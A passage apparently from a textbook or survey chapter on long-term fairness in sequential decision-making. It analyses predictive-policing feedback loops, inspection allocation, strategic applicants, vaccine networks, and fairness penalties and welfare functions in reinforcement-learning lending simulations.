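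Ensign and colleagues model the process as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Every day the police department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. The balls are the crime records, and the draw is the deployment decision. If A has a share x of the balls, and a visit turns up a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ in A and $\lambda_B$ in B, A's expected share of the new balls is

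$$\frac{x\,\lambda_A}{x\,\lambda_A+(1-x)\,\lambda_B}.$$

When the two crime rates are equal, the chance that the next ball added is a given colour equals that colour's current share, x, so nothing pulls the urn back toward an even split. The long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution that depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 609 and 379, the share stays close to 62%, so old records permanently determine where the police go.

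When the rates differ, the urn eventually sends the officer only to the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 in the limit. Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour. A at first gets 47.6% of the new balls, which lowers its share of the urn and therefore its share of later new balls. The shift can be very slow. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, with one visit a day, B would typically need about 370 years to reach 60% of the urn. Systems that discard old records can shift much faster, because new discoveries then make up more of the data.

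For a more realistic case, Ensign and colleagues used historical incident counts from Oakland and estimates of daily drug use based on public health data. Each ball had a 1% chance of vanishing after every round. They compared the busiest region, which had the most recorded incidents, with the runner-up and then with a randomly chosen region that had only seven incidents. The table gives the busiest region's share of patrols. The last column applies their formula for the urn without forgetting to the Oakland estimates.

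| Compared with | Recorded incidents | Share that matches estimated drug use | Long-run share, police discoveries only | Long-run share, half the weight on residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 609 and 379 | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Random region | 609 and 7 | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

Reports from residents greatly reduce the error but don't remove it. They help because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. The calculation assumes that people report crime at the true rate everywhere.

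To repair this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the department discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those in B. The retained records are then proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × $\lambda_A$ and 0.1 × 0.9 × $\lambda_B$, so the patrol shares cancel out. In the urn simulations, this brought deployment close to the correct shares. It also worked as a filter on the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the predictions remained noisy.

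The filter corrects for where officers go, but not for what they do there. If officers in A stop more people and record more minor offences per visit, the filtered data will still overstate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may fail when discovered and reported crime no longer tracks true crime rates. The original problem can arise without a sophisticated optimiser, because matching patrols to recorded crime is a poor criterion when the patrols produce the records.

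### Sites that change when inspectors visit

In the gym's attention-allocation environment, an agent divides a fixed number of inspectors among several sites at each step, for instance to find rat infestations, as in *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024). Each site's incident rate falls with attention and rises with neglect, whereas the crime rates in the urn model never change. D'Amour and colleagues, who built the environment, measured the largest gap between any two sites' probabilities of discovery, according to *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023).

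The simulator knows how many incidents the inspectors missed. A real city has to infer the number from a model of how inspection works, and *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) makes the fairness of an allocation depend on that model. Suppose site A has eight incidents and four inspectors, and site B has four incidents and two inspectors. If each inspector can deal with one incident, both sites have a discovery rate of 50%. If each inspector instead covers a tenth of a site and finds whatever is there, the rates are 40% and 20%. The same allocation passes under one assumption and fails badly under the other. (Even in the first case, A is left with four undiscovered incidents and B with two.)

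The experiments compare agents that look ahead with ones that don't. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022), which introduces a way to build fairness into training, used six inspectors and five sites. Every agent trained with PPO earned more reward over time than a greedy agent. Hu and colleagues measured short-term fairness by how evenly discoveries were spread across sites at each step, and long-term fairness by how evenly incidents came to be spread. The agent with the best short-term fairness was among the worst on long-term fairness and utility.

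A harder version in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* gives the sites different dynamics. At some sites, neglect raises the incident rate only slowly, so the allocator can send fewer inspectors there without losing much reward, and the bias grows. The sites that lose out are those where neglect reduces the reward least, which has little to do with how much their residents need inspections.

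The gap in discovery rates can also be zero while incidents rise at every site. In the version used by Hu and colleagues, the number of discoveries at a site is the smaller of the number of inspectors and the number of incidents, and the reward rises with discoveries and falls with misses. Suppose a city has six inspectors and three sites. If it sends two inspectors to each site every week, each site has one incident a week, and the inspectors find all three. The city could instead send all six to one site each week, in rotation. Suppose a site then has two incidents in the week after a visit, four in the next and six when the inspectors return. Each week the inspectors find six incidents and miss six at the other two sites. If a discovery earns 1 point and a miss loses 0.25, rotation scores 4.5 a week, while visiting every site weekly scores 3.

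Over a full cycle, rotation finds half the incidents at every site, so the fairness gap is zero, as it is under prevention. But rotation results in four times as many incidents. The learner chooses this bad policy because it satisfies the fairness criterion and earns rewards for discoveries. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* uses a reward that only penalises missed incidents, and prevention scores much higher than rotation under it.

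### Applicants who can raise their scores

In the college-admissions environment, applicants respond to the admission threshold by changing their scores, which is harder for one group than the other. A college that equalises true positive rates on last year's scores may therefore end up with unequal rates once applicants respond.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, analyse this kind of interaction as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a rule and the other responds. An institution announces a score threshold for each group. Each applicant can then manipulate their score (by cheating on an exam, say), improve (by studying, which also makes them qualified), or do nothing. They choose the option that most increases their chance of acceptance after subtracting its cost. Manipulation and improvement both raise the score by a random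 amount, but improvement costs more and tends to raise it further.

In this invented example, which follows their model, manipulation is the only action available to applicants. Qualified applicants in each group have scores spread evenly between 50 and 90, and the admission threshold is 70. The true positive rate is therefore 50% in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. Manipulation adds between 0 and 20 points to a score, with every amount equally likely. Its cost is 0.2 in group B and 0.7 in group A, meaning that applicants manipulate only if it raises their chance of admission by at least 20 percentage points in group B and 70 in group A.

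| Qualified applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate before manipulation | 50% | 50% |
| Scores at which manipulation pays | 64 to 70 | 54 to 70 |
| Share who manipulate | 15% | 40% |
| Their average chance of admission | 85% | 60% |
| True positive rate after manipulation | 63% | 74% |

Manipulation widens the gap in true positive rates from zero to 11 points, although the groups' original scores were identical and the college treated them identically. The college could close the gap by lowering group A's threshold to 65.5, but the true positive rate does not include applicants' manipulation costs. At the original threshold, manipulation raises group A's rate by about 13 points at a cost worth 10.5, and group B's by 24 points at a cost worth 8.

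Lowering the threshold for one group can also change what its members do. Suppose cheating reduces any applicant's utility by 0.2, while studying reduces it by 0.5 but reliably adds 30 points to their score. Applicants up to six points short of the threshold are better off cheating, and those between six and 30 points short are better off studying. If the college lowers group A's threshold from 70 to 60, an applicant with a score of 55 goes from 15 points short to five, and switches from studying to cheating. An applicant with a score of 35, who was too far below the old threshold to reach it by studying, now studies. The overall effect on the group depends on how many people are in each position.

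Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that the harmful effect can dominate. In experiments on partly synthetic data built from FICO credit-score statistics, when an institution ignored strategic behaviour, its fairness constraints could equalise decision rates while weakening the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. They argue that this can happen even if the groups differ only because of past disadvantages and now have the same opportunities to manipulate and improve. An auditor would see equal admission rates and could miss that fewer people in the disadvantaged group were becoming qualified.

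In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, an institution does better if it anticipates how applicants will respond. It sets stricter thresholds, so many applicants can no longer get in through low-effort manipulation and have a reason to study. It still leaves manipulation open to some qualified applicants with low scores, because it benefits from accepting them. It can also satisfy the fairness constraint while preserving or strengthening the incentive to improve, which they describe as improving fairness "for free".

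That conclusion generously assumes that every applicant is able to take every action. A stricter threshold does little for someone who would gain from a year of study but has to work. The institution also needs to know what manipulation and improvement require of each group and how well they work, and applicants who cheat have a reason to hide this.

### Vaccines that protect people who don't get them

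Vaccinating one person also protects the people they would have infected, so an equal chance of a vaccine doesn't imply an equal chance of staying healthy. Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Fair treatment allocations in social networks*, study this in the gym's disease-control environment. The state is a network of contacts in which everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, a susceptible person with k infected contacts catches the disease with probability

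$$1-(1-\tau)^k,$$

where τ is the chance of transmission from one contact. With τ = 0.25 and two infected contacts, the risk is 44%. An infected person recovers with probability ρ and is then immune. The agent decides who gets the available vaccines, and a vaccine moves a susceptible person straight to the immune state.

Equal treatment and equal risk can differ even with only three people in a row. Suppose the disease first reaches one of them at random, τ is 0.75, and an infected person recovers after one step. One of the three receives the only vaccine before the disease arrives. If the disease reaches that person first, there is no outbreak.

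| Policy | Chance of vaccine, each end | Chance of vaccine, middle | Infection risk, each end | Infection risk, middle | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 0% | 0% | 77.1% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| Equal chance of vaccine | 33.3% | 33.3% | 30.6% | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| Equal risk | 26.7% | 46.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Always vaccinate the middle | 0% | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 22.2% |

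An equal lottery leaves the middle person at higher risk because they have two contacts. A weighted lottery equalises the risk. Always vaccinating the middle person cuts the average risk much further than the weighted lottery does, and raises the risk for the people at the ends by only about two percentage points each. An allocator that required equal risk would keep the middle person's risk at 31% to spare the others that small increase.

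Atwood and colleagues studied a chain of 11 people with the same transmission and recovery rates. They found that no vaccine lottery held before the outbreak, however weighted, gives all 11 the same expected burden of disease. An allocator who waits to see who falls ill first can equalise the burden. Everyone does at least as well under this policy as under random allocation, but the average burden is higher than under the most efficient policy, which vaccinates the sick person's neighbour on the side with more people.

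Conflicts between groups can be sharper. Atwood and colleagues describe a network in which the first patient connects two tightly knit communities of different sizes. If only one vaccine is available, the most efficient choice is to protect the larger community, which leaves the smaller one exposed.

Two fairness criteria for allocating vaccines are poor proxies for equal protection. *Promoting Fair Vaccination Strategies Through Influence Maximization* (2024) defines equal treatment as giving each racial or income group vaccines in proportion to its population, but a group with more contacts per person can receive its full share and still have far more infections. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* takes need into account by counting vaccinations per new infection. But suppose one group has 100 vaccinations and 50 new infections,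 while another of the same size has 20 vaccinations and 10 new infections. Both get two vaccinations per infection, although the first group has five times as many infections.

In larger simulations, Atwood and colleagues gave one vaccine per step to the most central person in a synthetic network of 100 people, a few of whom had very many contacts. They used three definitions of centrality. Over 1,000 runs, moderately central people had the highest disease burden. They had too few contacts to be vaccinated early, but more than enough to catch the disease.

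The same pattern appeared in a real network of 34 karate-club members, with simulated infections. Without vaccines, the club averaged 58.01 sick days in total. Vaccinating the most central members first reduced this to between 25.17 and 25.61, depending on the definition. The most central members were at highest risk before vaccination, and members of intermediate centrality were at highest risk afterwards. Everyone's risk fell somewhat, so the policy didn't actively harm anyone. But an auditor who compared only the most and least central members could report a narrower gap without noticing that those in between were now worst off.

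The only reinforcement-learning agent in the study, a deep Q-network, did not beat these simple rules. It strongly favoured one of the club's two communities, though Atwood and colleagues caution against drawing much from this because its overall performance was poor. The agent's reward counted new infections across the whole club, with no fairness term, and it had to learn the contact network by trial and error.

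Atwood and colleagues assume that the allocator can see every contact and every infection, and they say that such precise targeting is not currently worthwhile in public health. However, research on reinforcement learning for disease control is growing rapidly, and Liu's *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026) reviews this work, including studies on allocating scarce resources.

### What these cases add to lending

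Random inspections can correct a city's discovery rates much as exploratory loans correct a bank's true positive rate, if they are frequent enough to keep up with sites that change in response. A college that admits some applicants at random will learn whether they are qualified, but not what they would have scored without coaching or whether a different threshold would have led them to study. A person's risk of infection depends on who else is vaccinated. The allocator or the applicants partly create the quantity that the fairness term equalises, so an auditor has to estimate what it would have been under a different policy.

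## Training with a fairness penalty or constraint

Once the designer has chosen a criterion, they must express it as a number that a learning algorithm can use. They can subtract a penalty with a fixed weight from the bank's profit, or set a limit on the gap between the groups and let a multiplier adjust the weight. Both methods penalize the gap without specifying how the bank should close it.

### How a multiplier rises and falls

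A fixed weight λ stays the same throughout training, while a multiplier changes it after every round. *Simulating Eutopia*, a July 2026 preprint by Palit, Das and colleagues, uses a typical rule. If ϑ is the largest gap allowed,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\text{clip}\left(\lambda+\eta\,\frac{\text{gap}-\vartheta}{\vartheta},\ \lambda_{\min},\ \lambda_{\max}\right),$$

where η sets the size of each adjustment and "clip" keeps λ between a floor and a cap. For TPR gaps, the preprint uses η = 0.1, an allowed gap of 0.10, a floor of 0.0001 and a cap of 10. A gap of 0.30 raises λ by 0.2 per round, and a gap of 0.05 lowers it by 0.05. If the gap is zero, a multiplier that starts at 0.5 reaches the floor after five rounds. From then on the learner is effectively maximising profit alone, until the gap exceeds 0.10 again.

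This is efficient if the limit covers everything the designer cares about. If it doesn't, the multiplier removes the penalty while the real problem continues. A fixed weight keeps the penalty in place, but the designer has to guess how large to make it, and if it is too small, the bank accepts the penalty.

### The cheapest way to close a gap

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people who would repay a loan, and the bank approves 50% of them in group A and 80% in group B. Raising group A's rate costs the bank 4 units of profit for every ten percentage points, because it also has to approve more people who default. Lowering group B's rate costs 3 units for every ten points, in lost business.

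| Route | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | Cost to the bank | Extra loans to creditworthy people in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A to B's level | 80% | 80% | 12 | 300 |
| Cut B to A's level | 50% | 50% | 9 | 0 |

The bank closes the gap by refusing 300 more creditworthy people in group B, and nobody in group A benefits. A larger penalty weight doesn't help. Below 3 units per ten points, the bank leaves the gap alone. Above 3, it cuts group B's loans, and this remains the higher-scoring option even at a penalty of 100.

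In practice, each further cut or increase would probably cost the bank more. If successive ten-point cuts in group B cost 3, 5 and 7 units, and successive ten-point increases in group A cost 4, 4.5 and 5, the bank cuts B once and raises A twice. Both groups end up at 70%, at a total cost of 11.5 units. How much group A gains still depends on the bank's costs, which the fairness term doesn't include.

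In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it levelling down when a system achieves equality in this way, by making some people worse off without making anyone better off. They argue for setting minimum standards for every group instead. In the example with constant costs, a minimum TPR of 70% for each group would cost the bank 8 units, less than the 9 it loses by cutting group B's loans. Another 200 creditworthy people in group A would get loans, and group B would lose nothing. A ten-point gap between the groups would remain, so a designer who values equal treatment for its own sake, or has a legal duty to provide it, might still object. The bank could also reach the minimum by approving many people who will default, since the TPR doesn't count them.

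Levelling down seems to have happened in a set of experiments with a berry-gathering game. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained agents that plant, ripen and eat berries on a grid. Half the agents could move only every second turn, to represent an impairment. The method, Fair-PPO, adds a penalty to PPO. For each pair of a slow and a fast agent, the penalty is

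$$\alpha\,|R_{\text{slow}}-R_{\text{fast}}|+\beta\,|V_{\text{slow}}-V_{\text{fast}}|.$$

The α part uses the rewards R that the agents have already collected, and the β part uses the rewards V that their neural networks predict. La Malfa and colleagues tried values of α and β from 0 to 1 and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 new games.

The reward disparity between slow and fast agents fell by up to 50 to 60%. But in the four policies that came closest to demographic parity, slow agents earned 44 to 53% less reward than under ordinary PPO, and fast agents earned 45 to 56% less. La Malfa and colleagues present this as a shared sacrifice and find it counterintuitive that the slow agents lost too.

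This is less surprising given that they define disparity as the difference between rewards. Suppose fast agents earn 100 and slow agents 60. Halving everyone's reward also halves the disparity, from 40 to 20, though slow agents still earn 60% as much as fast ones. Under the fairest policy, fast agents lost 56% of their reward and slow agents lost 53%, which in this example would leave them with 44 and 28.2. The disparity would fall by 60%, but slow agents would lose more than half their reward and still earn only 64% as much as fast ones.

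The forward-looking part also has a loophole. Its predictions come from the networks being trained, so training can make the predictions more alike without changing how the agents play. Actual rewards did become more equal in the tests, so the loophole can't explain the whole result.

Some versions of the penalty raised both groups' rewards. One compared games in which every agent was slow with games in which none was. With β at 0.75 and α at zero, it raised fast agents' rewards by 5% and slow agents' by 18%, and its unfairness score was 0.41. Choosing the policy with the lowest unfairness score, 0.25, would have reduced the two groups' rewards by 38% and 42%.

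### Trivial policies that comply

A bank can also comply by making the same decision for every applicant, or by refusing nearly everyone. A bank that approves 3% of one group and 1% of another passes any test that allows a five-point gap in approval rates, even though members of the first group are three times as likely to get a loan.

It can also ignore everything it knows about the applicant. Wen and colleagues prove that some decision processes have no policy that satisfies demographic parity. A solution always exists, however, if people's benefit depends only on the decision, as in their loan example, where every approval counts as 1. The proof takes one line: a policy that approves everyone with the same probability, whatever their record, satisfies parity. So the guarantee that a fair policy exists rests on a policy nobody would want. (Their simulated lender with a gap of zero used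 exactly this policy.)

One of Wen and colleagues' training methods ranks candidate policies by how close they come to meeting the fairness constraint, and ranks those that meet it by profit. A policy that ignores the applicant therefore scores well from the start. Only the search for profit moves the learner away from that policy, and Wen and colleagues warn that the search may stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

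Which trivial policy a learner adopts depends on the reward each one earns. In *Simulating Eutopia*, the average applicant has a 15% chance of default and the bank breaks even at 15.3%, so approving everyone earns a small profit and refusing everyone earns nothing.

### Equal opportunity and equal wealth in Eutopia

Eutopia is a lending simulator with a performative environment, meaning that people change their behaviour in response to the policy. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US census data. Men start about $13,000 richer on average. A repaid loan adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth, while a default or a refusal leaves wealth unchanged. The chance of default runs from 5% to 25% within each group, so the groups are equally risky overall. But people in the richer group apply more often, and each approval briefly encourages more applications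 from the same group.

Palit and colleagues compared two perspectives, one based on the groups' TPRs and the other on their average wealth. For each, they tried three fairness terms: a penalty on the gap between the groups, a bonus for the lower of the two figures (maximin) and a bonus for their sum. The lender trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, then operated for another 3,000 while continuing to learn. The researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

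The table shows results for a "performative" learner, which accounts for how the population will respond to its policy. Profit and wealth are in thousands of dollars, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

| Fairness term | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's gain ÷ women's | Loans per man, per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 | – |
| TPR gap | 7.44 | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 | 318, 80 |
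| TPR, maximin | 6.71 | 208 ± 1,329 | 1.23 | 231, 191 |
| TPR, sum | 6.76 | 535 ± 1,187 | 1.78 | 265, 152 |
| Wealth gap, learned multiplier | 1.30 | 72 ± 298 | 1.06 | 243, 227 |
| Wealth gap, fixed weight | 4.91 | 46.5 ± 82 | 1.05 | 174, 161 |
| Wealth, maximin | 1.27 | 3,082 ± 27 | 0.10 | 80, 790 |
| Wealth, sum | 4.72 | 1,956 ± 1,013 | 0.14 | 71, 512 |

With the penalty on the TPR gap, the lender met the target early. The multiplier fell to its floor within 40 episodes and stayed there for more than 93% of the run, so the lender was free to maximise profit. It approved 65% of applications from each group, but men filed 5.8 million and women 1.5 million. The final wealth gap was 1,087, compared with 1,181 with no fairness term. The difference is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so the penalty had no clear effect on the wealth gap.

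The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5 to 7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the men's share rose to 12%. By the end, therefore, only about one borrower in eight was a woman. Under the three TPR terms, 15 to 26% of each group never received a single loan. The multiplier worked as intended here, and the lender didn't need a loophole. The failure lies in the criterion, which places no value on loans to people who don't apply. (It doesn't quite measure creditworthiness either. The simulator counts people as creditworthy if a model predicts an income above $50,000, not if they would repay.)

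The constraint on the wealth gap is harder to satisfy permanently, because the richer group's extra applications keep reopening the gap. Its multiplier reached the cap of 10 by episode 545 and then swung between the cap and the floor for the rest of the run. The final gap was only 72, but profit fell to 1.30 million, about a sixth of what the unconstrained lender earned.

The preprint's headline result, a gap of 46.5 at two-thirds of the unconstrained profit, comes from a different run, in which Palit and colleagues fixed the weight at 1.87. They chose this value because the learned multipliers for the TPR gap and the wealth gap crossed there during the initial training. In the main text, they attribute the success of the wealth-gap penalty to a multiplier that keeps adjusting, but the fixed weight produced the best figures. The learned multiplier seems to have done worse because it swung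 during training. With the fixed weight, the lender approved fewer and safer applicants, at almost the same rate in both groups.

### How far to trust the Eutopia results

Palit and colleagues recommend penalising the wealth gap and then judge policies mainly by that gap and a closely related ratio, so it is not very surprising that the penalty does well. Refusing everybody would have scored best on the wealth gap, since it leaves the gap at its initial 13.2.

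The fixed weight produced the smallest gap, but it left both groups poorer than the runner-up, the learned multiplier, did. The gap alone does not show this. An average loan is about $30,000, so each repaid loan adds about $5,100 to the borrower's wealth. Based on the number of loans and the default rates, the average woman gained an estimated $730,000 under the fixed weight and $990,000 under the learned multiplier. Men also gained less under the fixed weight. If the aim were only to make women richer, the maximin term on wealth would have been best by a wide margin, with 790 loans per woman, though men received only 80 each.

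No one in Eutopia can lose money by borrowing. The preprint describes the failure of equal opportunity as reproducing the delayed impact that Liu and colleagues found, but the borrowers in that earlier work lost credit when they defaulted. Eutopia shows a fairness term having almost no effect rather than causing harm. Because defaults do not hurt borrowers, Eutopia also favours policies that lend widely. With the learned multiplier, the lender approved three-quarters of applications, and 14.5% of its loans ended in default.

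Some of the gaps are small partly because the preprint averages each group's wealth across seeds before taking the difference. If men finish ahead under some seeds and women under others, these gaps cancel. For the learned multiplier on wealth, this method gives a gap of 72, while the gaps in the individual runs average 252. The gap of 208 under the maximin term on TPRs has a standard deviation of 1,329 and is probably even less typical of a single run.

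The comparison between learners is also weaker than it appears. A standard policy-gradient learner, which ignores the population's response, approved almost everyone under five of the six fairness terms. Its approval rates for men and women differed by about a percentage point at most, while men's wealth grew ten times as fast as women's. The fairness terms probably didn't cause this apparent trivial compliance, because the same learner behaved in much the same way with no fairness term at all.

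Soft actor-critic, another standard learner, did better than the performative learner under the wealth-gap penalty, ending with a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million. Palit and colleagues report this in an appendix and exclude it from the main comparison because soft actor-critic settled on nearly the same score cut-off under most of the fairness terms. That is a fair reason to doubt that it responds to fairness terms in general, and its gap was above 1,000 under the other five. But its result under the wealth-gap penalty contradicts the preprint's claim that performative learning beats its standard counterparts on every metric in every scenario.

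The performative learner also has information a bank would lack. It plans with an internal model of how the simulated population responds, and its training reward uses each applicant's true chance of default, even for applicants it is likely to refuse.

The results also depend on the simulator's settings. The average gap under the learned multiplier rose from 252 to 1,201 when Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response, and to 673 when they doubled the initial wealth difference. The gap stayed small under some seeds but not others. These tests didn't include the fixed weight of 1.87, so there is no evidence that it would work elsewhere. Eutopia does show convincingly that a TPR constraint can be met early and then stop influencing the lender while wealth keeps diverging.

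### Penalising decisions that widen the gap

A fixed penalty in the reward forces the designer to defend a particular exchange rate between profit and fairness. In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, Yu, Qin and colleagues propose changing the advantage instead, which rates each decision against the policy's average. Their method is the one that later papers call A-PPO or POCAR. If $\Delta_t$ is the gap before a decision, $\Delta_{t+1}$ the gap after it and ω the tolerance, the new advantage is

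$$\hat A'_t=\beta_0\hat A_t+\beta_1\min(0,\ \omega-\Delta_t)+\beta_2\min(0,\ \Delta_t-\Delta_{t+1}),$$

where the β₂ part applies only if the gap already exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the gap is 0.20. The β₁ part then subtracts 0.15β₁ whatever the lender decides. In standard policy-gradient training, this has no effect on average because it doesn't favour one decision over another, so most of the useful guidance must come from the β₂ part. If a decision widens the gap to 0.21, this part subtracts 0.01β₂, and if the gap narrows, it subtracts nothing. The β₂ part doesn't distinguish between approving a creditworthy person in group A and refusing one in group B, so levelling down is still possible.

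Yu and colleagues compared this advantage method with a fixed penalty in the reward, unconstrained lenders and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO treats the fairness limit separately from profit and tries to stay within it while improving the policy. In a lending simulation with seven credit scores, the advantage method earned more than an equal-opportunity lender that knew everyone's true chance of repayment, and its fairness was competitive. CPO was among the fairest lenders but made no profit. Profit roughly followed the number of loans in these tests, so CPO probably lent very little. In the vaccine simulation, CPO was again one of the fairest methods but had the lowest reward.

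Every fairness-constrained lender except CPO earned more than the unconstrained ones. An unconstrained lender can use any policy a constrained one can, so the constraint can't raise earnings if each learner has found its best policy. The unconstrained learners had probably settled on lending too little, and the fairness term happened to push the constrained ones toward making more loans.

The advantage method did only slightly better than a simple reward penalty in lending and no better in the vaccine simulation. Its lead was clearest in a harder version of the inspection problem, with six inspectors and ten sites, where it was fairer and earned more reward. CPO was about as fair there, but the advantage method, which is based on PPO, trained two to three times faster.

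The designer still has to choose how to weight reward against fairness. Yu and colleagues set the weights β₀, β₁ and β₂ to 0.05, 0.32 and 0.63 for inspections and to 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for lending. These choices are as open to challenge as a fixed penalty. The method also controls only the gap the designer chose. In the later loan simulation by Hu and colleagues, it kept the short-term gap small while the groups' credit scores diverged.

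### Changing the rewards and observations

A designer can also leave the learning algorithm alone and change what it learns from. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, do this with a measure of how differently two applicants behave from the learner's point of view. The distance between applicants i and j is

$$d(i,j)=|R_i-R_j|+\gamma\,W(i',j'),$$

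where R is the expected reward under the current policy, γ is the discount factor, and W measures how far apart the applicants are likely to be at the next step. Scores in the two groups may hardly overlap, so the method compares people of similar rank, for example the top quarter of each group.

The method, called Bisimulator, reduces this distance by adding to the reward a learned correction that can differ by group, and by adjusting how credit scores appear to the lender. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then maximises the corrected reward with no constraint.

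Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues prove that the difference between two applicants' expected future rewards can't exceed the distance between the applicants, and conclude that shrinking this distance produces demographic parity. But they define parity by the rewards that the groups bring to the decision-maker, whereas Wen and colleagues measured the benefit to applicants separately. In lending, the theorem therefore implies that the groups become equally valuable to the bank, as measured by the corrected reward, though the bank may still treat one group worse than the other.

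The correction can also reduce a disparity by making the better-off group worse off. Suppose the bank expects to lose 0.2 on an applicant from group A and gain 0.3 on the matching applicant from group B. Adding 0.5 to the reward for the group A applicant brings the difference in rewards to zero and makes both loans look profitable, so the learner approves both. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for the group B applicant also brings the difference to zero, but it makes both loans look unprofitable, so the learner refuses both.

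In the lending experiment, the correction worked in the generous direction. The results below are averages over ten seeds.

| Lender | Profit | Credit gap | TPR, advantaged group | TPR, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness term | 3,869 | 3.02 | 95% | 42% |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 3,440 | 2.52 | 94% | 72% |
| Advantage method (A-PPO) | 3,366 | 2.31 | 87% | 84% |
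| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 | 2.28 | 100% | 98% |
| Bisimulator | 3,583 | 2.24 | 100% | 100% |
| Bisimulator, rewards only | 3,568 | 2.22 | 100% | 100% |

A lender that approved everyone would also have a TPR of 100%. Repayment in this simulation is partly random, so to approve every person who would have repaid, a lender has to approve almost everyone who might. Bisimulator and ELBERT-PO therefore probably approved nearly everyone. Bisimulator earned only about 7% less than the unconstrained lender, which suggests that lending this widely cost little here. The credit gap narrowed, but that could have happened whether borrowers' average scores rose or fell.

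Changing the observations can also mislead lenders and auditors. In the full version, Bisimulator learned to show the lender larger score increases after repayments by the disadvantaged group, and smaller decreases after defaults. The gap between groups in the scores the lender saw became much smaller than the gap in the true scores, which still determined who could repay. Suppose a borrower's true score implies a 50% chance of repayment and the adjusted score implies 80%. A bank that breaks even at 80% would approve the loan despite the 50% chance of default. If an auditor also uses the adjusted scores, the gap appears to close even if the borrowers' finances don't improve.

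Adjusting scores can be reasonable. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues note that banks may already override a credit score in some circumstances, and that people with a short credit history often have low scores even if they are reliable. An adjustment that corrects such an error makes the observation more accurate. But the method selects adjustments that make the groups look more alike, whether or not they improve accuracy. A bank that used it would need to keep the original scores and check repayments against them.

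In the college-admissions experiment, the designer could adjust how much it cost applicants to raise their test scores. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compare lowering this cost for the disadvantaged group to subsidised education. In practice someone would have to pay for that subsidy, and a college couldn't provide it by editing its own data. The TPR for disadvantaged applicants rose from 22% under ordinary PPO to 100%, but the version that changed only the rewards achieved the same rate and a slightly lower average cost of admission. In both experiments, then, the designer could have achieved nearly all the measured benefit without altering the scores or the costs.

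## Replacing parity with a welfare function

Utilities of (4, 4), (1, 1) and (0, 0) all have a gap of zero, so a learner that only has to close the gap can do so by making the better-off group worse off. A welfare function depends on the utilities themselves. If it rises with every group's utility, making one group worse off lowers the score unless another group gains. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argued for training on such functions because they take into account the welfare of everyone involved. The designer gives up a target for the gap, since the policy with the highest welfare may leave the groups with very different utilities.

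### Alpha-fairness

Mo and Walrand proposed alpha-fairness in 2000 for sharing capacity on computer networks. If $u_i$ is the utility of group i, welfare is

$$W_\alpha=\sum_i\frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha\neq 1),\qquad W_1=\sum_i\log u_i.$$

At α = 0, the welfare function is the sum of the groups' utilities, which does not depend on how the groups share the total. At α = 1, it is the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. This is equivalent to Nash welfare because it is highest where the product of the utilities is highest. As α grows, the lowest utility gets more weight, and in the limit the function becomes maximin.

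Suppose a city has a budget of 1. Group 1 turns a share b of it into 4b units of utility, and group 2 turns the rest into 1 − b units. At the best split, moving a little money either way doesn't change welfare to first order, so $4(4b)^{-\alpha}=(1-b)^{-\alpha}$, which gives $u_1/u_2=4^{1/\alpha}$.

| α | Budget for group 1 | Utility, group 1 | Utility, group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
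| 0.5 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 (Nash) | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Maximin limit | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The protection against levelling down holds for every finite α but weakens in the limit, where the welfare function becomes maximin. Maximin gives (0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 3) the same score, so cutting the second group's utility from 3 to 0.8 does not change the learner's score. A designer can fix this by breaking ties in favour of the outcome with the higher next-lowest utility.

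### What a choice of alpha commits the designer to

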